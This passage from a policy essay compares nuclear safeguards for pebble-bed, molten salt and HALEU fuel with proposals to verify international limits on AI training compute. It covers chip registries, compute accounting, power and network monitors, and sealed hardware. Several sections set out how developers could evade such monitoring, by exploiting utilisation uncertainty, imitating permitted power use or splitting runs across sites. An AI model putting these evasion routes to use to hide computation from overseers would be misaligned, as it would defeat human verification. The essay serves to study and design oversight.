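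The isotope argument has similar limits. The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kg for both high-burnup and weapon-grade plutonium. The US Department of Energy has said publicly that plutonium from power reactors can be used in weapons, as Kemp, Lyman and colleagues point out in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (*Science*, 2024). A state could also remove pebbles before they reached full burnup, which is presumably why Forsberg and Kadak would keep partly burnt fuel under safeguards.

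### What difficulty adds to detection

Dilution gives inspectors one definite advantage. If a state has to make many separate removals to collect a significant quantity, cameras and radiation monitors have more chances to detect them.

Suppose a monitoring system has only a 10% chance of noticing each removal. This is an illustration, not a measured figure. Two or three light-water assemblies contain 8 kg of plutonium, so the chance of noticing at least one of three removals is:

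1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

At a pebble-bed reactor that stored its spent fuel in canisters of 2,000 pebbles, the state would have to take at least 26 canisters:

1 − 0.9²⁶ ≈ 94%

This is the best part of the self-protection argument, and it supports putting effort into controlling movement. But the calculation assumes that each removal is an independent chance of detection. If the state finds one way to deceive the camera and the monitor together, it can use it 26 times, and the chance of detection may be no higher than 10%. A government that controls the building, the power supply and the staff would probably find this easier than a thief would.

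Dilution and radiation do not make a material balance more accurate. The balances Sandia simulated with 1% errors would miss a loss of 8 kg just as often if the salt were safe to handle. Even with dilution, less than 1% of a large reactor's salt could contain the 8 kg, so a state would not have to take most of it.

Lyman's older criticism of reprocessing plants therefore also applies here. A material balance with too large an error cannot rule out a diversion, however difficult that diversion would have been. Unlike the fuel's radioactivity, good seals and monitors can supply the missing evidence.

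Kim argues that accounting is most important after seals and cameras have failed. In 2003, an accident at the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary broke up fuel assemblies that inspectors could previously count. Workers put the rubble in containers, and gamma-ray and neutron measurements then re-verified the material with what Kim calls "gram precision". That worked for a limited amount of solid debris, but after a similar loss of records at a large salt reactor, inspectors might be left with an uncertainty of tens of kilograms.

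Kim also gives reasons why a salt reactor should be easier to account for than a large reprocessing plant. Far less material passes through it each year, and in many designs the plutonium stays mixed with fission products. But Kim warns that the material inside the reactor could still add a large error to the accounts, and questions whether the IAEA would accept an approach in which material "checks in, but doesn't check out". Oak Ridge later proposed a similar approach for American operators with its control boundary.

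Inspectors could reasonably accept a rough plutonium figure as long as they have an unbroken record from two independent systems, as they do at a light-water reactor. The designer would also have to show how inspectors could recover if the record broke. A regulator concerned with theft can accept more uncertainty, because guards, alarms and the danger of handling the fuel all make theft harder.

### HALEU and the 20% line

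The self-protection argument applies mostly to used fuel. Workers can handle fresh uranium fuel with little shielding, and in some salt designs this fuel may arrive as a concentrate. Because such fuel would be neither very radioactive nor very dilute, its enrichment matters much more.

Most designers of HALEU reactors prefer 19.75% enrichment, at which one significant quantity is about 380 kg of uranium, a fifth of the amount at 4%. HALEU would also need less further enrichment than 4% fuel to reach weapon grade. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) reports that projects under development need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of HALEU. A reactor with 20 tonnes at 19.75% would contain more than 50 significant quantities.

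TRISO fuel spreads this uranium out again. If each pebble held 9 g of uranium, as the PBMR's did, but enriched to 19.75%, about 42,000 fresh pebbles would contain a significant quantity, roughly half as many as at the PBMR. *Reducing Proliferation Risks* estimates that a thief would need about 150,000 pebbles, or two years' supply, for one weapon. That estimate concerns direct use in a weapon, whereas the IAEA's significant quantity is a planning figure that allows for further enrichment.

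Since the 1970s most governments have treated 20% enrichment as the threshold for uranium that could be used directly in a weapon. Kemp and colleagues argue that this threshold is too high for the quantities that power reactors would use. They trace it to a 1954 review by the US Atomic Energy Commission, which concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% could not be used in a weapon in any quantity. Enough uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% could be, so the commission allowed exports of it only in smaller amounts.

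American security rules later exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20%, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted that threshold in 1979. The reasons remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest the exemption seemed harmless because HALEU was rare and research reactors used little of it. They want the government's weapons laboratories to review the risk and independent experts to check the result. In the meantime, they would limit power reactor fuel to 10–12% enrichment, or protect larger quantities above that level as strictly as highly enriched uranium.

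The American Nuclear Society (2024) replied in an open letter that safeguards on HALEU already work. Research reactors have used it for more than 60 years, the society wrote, with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also argued that:

- making a weapon from HALEU would be highly complex, and impossible with some types of fuel
- Kemp and colleagues had proposed an enrichment limit before the review they were asking for
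- any new definition should come from international agreement through the IAEA, not from the United States alone

The dispute continued in *Science* on January 31, 2025, with a letter from the society's president and a response from Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel, according to Energy Central's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*.

The record of research reactors is weaker evidence than the society suggests, because a power reactor may hold many times as much HALEU. The society's criticism of the claim that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb" is stronger. The IAEA estimates that turning even highly enriched uranium into weapon components would take at least a week, and separating uranium from TRISO particles would presumably add time. But the IAEA's estimate of 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to below 20% may be too long if a state could use the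 uranium without enriching it further.

Outsiders cannot settle the technical question, because much of the evidence is secret. Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), responded in January 2025 that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form. NNSA (2025) also said that its own evaluations were largely classified and that it was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies.

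### Why pebbles and salt do not fit American rules

American rules base protection and accounting requirements partly on enrichment. The Department of Energy, which authorises some demonstration reactors itself, classifies HALEU differently from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The table shows the categories for large quantities of uranium, taken from a Sandia presentation, *PPS Alignment Between DOE-NE and NRC* (Evans, 2026).

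| Uranium enrichment | NRC category | Department of Energy category |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | I | I |
| From 10% to just under 20% | II | IV |
| Below 10% | III | IV |

Category I requires the operator to prevent theft, while Category II has so far required early detection. A company could therefore demonstrate a HALEU reactor under the department's lowest category and then have to meet Category II rules for a commercial licence. Sandia is comparing the two sets of rules to help companies avoid designing their security twice.

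The department also treats dilute material somewhat less strictly. Evans's chart places plutonium at concentrations of 10% or more in Category I and a reprocessing plant with more dilute plutonium in Category II. The IAEA does not adjust its significant quantity for dilution.

Pebble-bed reactors fall between two sets of accounting rules. The simpler rules for light-water reactors rely on counting large, identifiable assemblies. The Category II rules were written for factories that process powders and solutions, and they set tighter limits on measurements and losses. Kovacic and colleagues point out that pebbles are separate pieces, so they are not true bulk material either. No licensed light-water reactor is in Category II, so the commission has no power reactor precedent to follow. Kovacic and colleagues advise companies to agree on an accounting plan with the commission before applying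 for a licence.

A national regulator also has to worry about the theft of a single spent pebble, which the IAEA would not see as a sign of diversion. The pebble's radiation protects it from a careless thief, but someone with shielding could carry it far more easily than a fuel assembly and use it to harm people.

Liquid fuel fits the reactor rules even less well, because it does not stay in large, heavy objects. Hogue and colleagues warn that the nuclear material in some process streams may not be very radioactive either, because many designs remove fission products from the salt or separate fissile material for reuse. Companies may still ask to be excused from Category I accounting by arguing that high radiation or restricted access makes theft implausible. The commission would have to test that argument separately for each tank and pipe.

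Hogue and colleagues recommend that the commission encourage companies to track material throughout the plant, without imposing every Category I requirement on them.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) rules. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules for new kinds of reactor. The NRC describes its security requirements as graded, meaning they vary with the risk. A company can now license a design unlike a light-water reactor with fewer exceptions, but it still has to work out an accounting plan.

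In June 2026, the commission proposed a larger change to security rules and acknowledged that its Category II rules date from 1979 and have gaps (NRC, 2026). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it ordered extra protection at fuel plants in Categories I and III. It did not develop equivalent measures for Category II because the only licensees with such material operated small non-power reactors.

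Under the proposal, operators would have to detect theft of Category II material promptly, whereas the present standard is early detection. They would also have to store the material in a controlled area and delay anyone trying to steal it in bulk. These changes concern guards, barriers and alarms, and would not require operators to measure the fuel more accurately.

The stricter rules would matter most at fuel factories and for fuel that has not yet reached a reactor's protected area. Inside that area, the commission would exempt power reactors from the Category II rules because stronger protection against sabotage already applies. But the same proposal would loosen the sabotage rules by removing the minimum of ten armed responders per site and letting some operators rely on local police if the commission approved. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability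 to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls the HALEU provision a "bright spot" in a plan that Lyman otherwise condemns as a way for reactor owners to save money.

The commission accepted comments on the proposal until July 27, 2026. It has planned a separate rule for microreactors, which is more likely than the proposal to affect how operators account for fuel. The Health Physics Society (HPS, 2026) lists that rule as affecting Part 74, which covers material accounting, and Part 75, which covers IAEA safeguards in the United States.

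### The IAEA's goals have stayed the same

The IAEA has not publicly changed its significant quantities or timeliness goals for HALEU, pebbles or molten salt. The figures in its 2022 glossary still apply, including the one-year timeliness goal for all uranium enriched below 20%.

Lyman and Christopher Fichtlscherer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have proposed treating HALEU as a direct-use material, the IAEA's term for material that a state could use in a weapon without further enriching or irradiating it. The American Nuclear Society (2026) listed their paper on possible verification goals in its August conference programme.

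If the IAEA adopted the idea, the largest practical change might be in timing. Fresh direct-use material has a one-month timeliness goal, so inspectors might have to verify HALEU at fuel factories and in fresh fuel stores twelve times as often. The change would also affect microreactors that arrive with fresh fuel inside. It would matter less once a reactor had been running for some time, because the plutonium in its fuel already has a three-month goal.

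For spent pebbles and used salt, Kim suggests that the IAEA could give more weight to each country's capabilities. The present goals assume that a state may have a secret reprocessing plant. If the agency has good evidence that a country has no such plant, it could inspect that country's reactors less often. The self-protection argument supports this change better than it supports accepting a larger loss. Difficult processing delays a weapon, which can justify a longer interval between inspections, but 8 kg of plutonium is still a significant quantity once a state has separated it.

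## What does this experience offer for verifying AI computing?

If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, each would want proof that the others were complying. Training sets a model's billions of numerical weights, and for the most advanced models it takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The chips have serial numbers, so inspectors could count them. But as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, training a harmful model requires the same hardware as training a useful one, and the two differ at most in code and data.

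A chip is therefore more like a reactor than like a fuel assembly. Counting chips shows how much computation an owner could perform, but not what the owner used the chips for. In safeguards terms, an undeclared training run at a known data centre would be misuse, removing chips from the accounts would be diversion, and a secret data centre would be an undeclared facility.

### Early proposals

Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check past training runs:

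1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip records a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps a record of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors test whether that record would really have produced the fingerprint.
3. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that an owner cannot build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for fingerprints and signs of tampering. As with a fleet of identical microreactors, sampling works best when a violation involves many units:

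chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − share of chips holding evidence)^(number inspected)

A run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days would need about 3,800 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip in 2023, working at full speed. If the owner had 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine a little over 60 a month to have a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit estimated that a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need 232,000 examinations a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

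The workload would be larger now. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, which would double the estimate if Shavit's other assumptions held. Detecting smaller runs also takes more examinations, roughly ten times as many for a run a tenth of the size.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, drew cautiously optimistic lessons from the nuclear record. The strongest verification systems had no known major failures, but weaker early systems did have them, most notably in Iraq, where a secret weapons programme operated in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. Baker recommended starting with a limited system for AI that governments could strengthen later, and developing inspection methods that protect secrets. But Baker found no nuclear precedent for verifying what software had done.

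### Comparing the methods

The table matches later proposals with methods used or planned at nuclear plants. The comparisons marked as inferences are based on how the methods work, not on claims in the proposals.

| Nuclear method | AI counterpart | Basis for the comparison | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item accounting | Registry of chips by serial number | Baker; *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Companies use some location checks; no international registry |
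| Material balance | Comparing computation performed with computation declared | Inference | Proposed; key estimates unsolved |
| Boundary control | Network and power monitoring | Inference | Network devices proposed; power monitoring tested |
| Sealed core | Tamper-resistant hardware that logs its own work | Inference | Some security features in use; no working meters |

The chip registry is the closest match. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it "analogous to nuclear material accountancy" and notes that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. With so few factories, inspectors could record new chips where they are made.

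Companies are already adopting some of these checks to enforce American export rules. In December 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies outside the United States to use location verification and accept on-site checks, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests going further, for example by asking buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. Such checks could serve as a trial for a future treaty, but they only verify a seller's customers, while a treaty inspector would also have to consider that the seller's own government might be cheating.

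A registry would also start with gaps. Of the 20.2 million chips Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave around a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, but if they were all H100s working together at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours.

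### A balance of computation

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, began with an IAEA distinction between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. For known data centres, they propose "compute accounting", which resembles a material balance:

unaccounted computation = computation performed − computation declared and verified

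Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The unexplained 1% of this is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the work of 1,000 of the chips over the same period. That is about a third of the 10²⁵ training operations above which the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Developers of such models have had extra duties since August 2025.

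Under the usual detection rule (3.3 times the standard error), a standard error of 1% means that the smallest hidden run inspectors could reliably detect is about 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU threshold. At a data centre with a million chips, the same percentage error could hide a run ten times as large, just as a 1% error could hide more nuclear material in a large molten salt reactor than in a small one.

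An error as low as 1% may be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation (the share of its capacity in use) can vary from below 1% to around 90%, and that there is no simple way to work it out from physical measurements. Chips also often repeat operations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The table applies such uncertainties to the 100,000-chip example.

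| What the inspectors do not know | Unexplained operations in 90 days | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the total | 3 × 10²⁴ | One-third |
| Whether utilisation was 40% or 42% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 times |
| Whether utilisation was 40% or 50% | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 8 times |
| Whether a third of the operations were repeats | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 10 times |

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the uncertainty. One is for inspectors to assume that the operator ran every declared job efficiently, then calculate how many chip-hours the jobs should have taken. This makes it harder for an operator to hide undeclared work by claiming that declared jobs ran inefficiently, but it could raise false alarms. If inspectors assumed 50% utilisation and an honest operator achieved only 40%, a fifth of the operator's chip-hours would be unexplained.

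Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used, much as they can use a reactor's heat to estimate the most plutonium it could have made. But the energy needed per operation depends on the type of work, the chip's temperature and how much data it moves. One set of readings might also fit several jobs. In a simplified example, one server's readings fit either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare 100 operations on each server but perform 200 on each, hiding half the work. Baker and colleagues would counter this by rejecting inefficient combinations of jobs.

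The remaining approach is to check whether the pattern of power use matches the declared work. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) cites a test in which power readings from Nvidia H200 chips distinguished training, other AI work and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. That is encouraging, but inspectors would have to distinguish a declared training run from an undeclared one. An operator might also shape a job's power use to imitate permitted work, a possibility that Baker and colleagues say needs research.

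### Network monitors and sealed hardware

Inspectors who cannot measure computation precisely could monitor the data moving into, out of and around a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture this traffic for later checks. The device is meant to let both sides trust the record without trusting each other's processors.

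Oak Ridge's control boundary for molten salt reactors also relies on monitoring its openings, but a boundary works better for plutonium than for computation. A state has to take plutonium out of the reactor to use it in a weapon, and irradiated salt is easy to detect. A prohibited training run could take place entirely inside a data centre, and the finished weights might leave among ordinary data. Inspectors would need monitors between the chips as well as at the outer connection, and a way to check that the traffic matched the declared work.

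Sealed hardware could record computation more directly. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose adding a protected processor that issues receipts for a chip's work. Adding up the receipts from all the devices that contributed to a result could show how many operations it took. As with a sealed reactor core, inspectors would have to verify the equipment before relying on the seal.

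But unlike a sealed core, which keeps its fuel inside, a sealed chip constantly takes in new data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an operator could hide the results of an earlier run in this "external data". The count would then restart from zero, even though the new run built on the old one. The hardware could record all incoming data and delay using it, but preventing one large run from building on another might require a delay of months.

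Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use chip features, network monitors and physical sensors, while the other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. This extends the principle behind the IAEA's dual surveillance of sealed cores. But the technical layers are much less mature than nuclear seals. Chips already have some security features, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that there are no working prototypes of chips that meter their own computation. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

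### Training spread across many sites

Even accurate monitoring at each data centre could miss a run that a developer splits into smaller jobs at different cloud companies so that no company sees the total. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "compute structuring". The companies would find it hard to detect without sharing information.

The groups of chips have to exchange results, but newer training methods let them do so less often. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that each site's power and data use may look like ordinary non-AI work. It suggests controlling the chips themselves as a fallback.

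*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines a particularly difficult case for the developer, in which each site has the equivalent of at most 16 H100s and a consumer internet connection, and the authorities search internet traffic, power use and satellite images for signs of the run. If slow connections caused no losses, about 200 such sites could perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. In practice there would be losses, so the developer would need more chips or time.

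The next table uses the same chip speed and utilisation to show how long a single site would take. Koopmanschap and Barten review eight proposed agreements and verification schemes, four of which would ban training above a set limit. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of satellite detection.

| Chips at the site | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ | Could satellites identify it? |
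|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years | No |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Usually, unless concealed |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Yes, and hard to conceal |

Inspectors would mainly have to find very large sites or groups of smaller ones to enforce the highest limit, but enforcing the lowest would mean finding 1,000 chips that could finish a run in a month. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite identified every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the size needed for 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones.

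A state that diverts plutonium in small amounts still has to bring it together, whereas sites that share a training run only have to exchange data. To address this, Shavit proposes sampling chips from all owners as if they belonged to one. That requires a nearly complete registry of chips and would probably be feasible only for the largest runs.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The basic accounting equation works for plutonium because the material still exists when nobody is monitoring it. When about 69 kg seemed to be missing from the fuel factory at Tokai, the operator could clean the gloveboxes and recover most of it. But a chip does not retain the computation it performed last month, so if the logs are missing, inspectors may have nothing left to measure.

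Unlike plutonium, unused chip time cannot be stored, so inspectors have no large inventory to measure at the start and end of each period. They can also rerun parts of a declared training job to see whether they get the claimed result, but this cannot reveal a job that nobody declared.

Model weights create a different problem because they can be copied. Unlike a state that returns 8 kg of diverted plutonium, a developer that hands over a prohibited model may still have a copy. Shavit acknowledges that weights could be copied without detection and that a finished model could run on consumer chips. Verification would therefore have to catch a prohibited training run before it finished, or make detection likely enough to deter developers from starting one.

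Inspectors would have little time to detect prohibited training. A state that diverts plutonium still has to turn it into a weapon, but a model may be usable as soon as training ends. A 100,000-chip data centre could perform 10²⁵ operations in three days, so monthly inspections would come too late. Shavit suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the prohibited amount of computation and sampling chips continuously, which would take more inspections.

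Computation also lacks a stable significant quantity. For planning purposes, 8 kg of plutonium is as significant today as it was decades ago. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so governments would have to keep lowering their threshold. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that now takes 10²⁵ operations would take 10²⁴ in a little over three years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searches for hidden data centres would fail first as the threshold fell, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings.

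Negotiators gave operators of centrifuge enrichment plants two hours to cover commercial secrets before an unannounced inspection. An AI developer's secrets are harder to cover because the weights, code and data are the evidence inspectors would need. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that each gain in assurance may expose something valuable, and that better AI analysis would help inspectors learn more than they were meant to. Daley compares this tradeoff with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty signed that year left out a ban on underground tests, which would have required those inspections.

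Technical methods could limit what inspectors learn. Shavit proposes that they compare digital fingerprints without seeing the weights, and Baker and colleagues suggest automated tests that report only whether the developer complied. Both the inspectors and the developer would have to trust the equipment, and engineers have not yet shown that such a system would withstand a determined government.

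### How useful is the comparison?

Some critics reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because inspectors can measure nuclear material but have no comparable way to measure what an AI model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that such an agency would copy the IAEA's structure but lack the kind of physical evidence that supports the IAEA's conclusions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that experts can check nuclear measurements independently, whereas current methods for examining AI models do not give conclusive evidence of danger.

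This objection is strongest against agreements that limit what models can do, and weaker against limits on hardware. To verify a cap on how many chips a country may own, inspectors would only need accurate declarations and a way to find hidden data centres. But Baker and colleagues caution that even a perfectly verified limit on computation might not reduce the danger it was meant to address.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Common objections to the comparison are that software is hard to monitor, private companies play a larger role in AI, and governments do not agree on the risks. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful because it also shows which nuclear methods would not work for AI. Daley likewise calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control can help people think about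 inspections and secrecy, but a country that expects a lasting advantage from leading in AI may have no reason to accept limits.

Supporters reply that nuclear safeguards also began modestly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's first guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. This history is a good reason to try chip registries and monitoring before a treaty depends on them, but it does not show that the harder problem of verifying computation can be solved.

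To stop large training runs now, governments would probably have to switch off data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites, as David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, suggests in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider a complete shutdown the most reliable fallback at known sites. Inspectors could then count the chips, seal the power connections and return to check the seals, much as they work at a light-water reactor. They would no longer have to estimate how much computation had taken place, but the shutdown would also stop the data centre's useful work.
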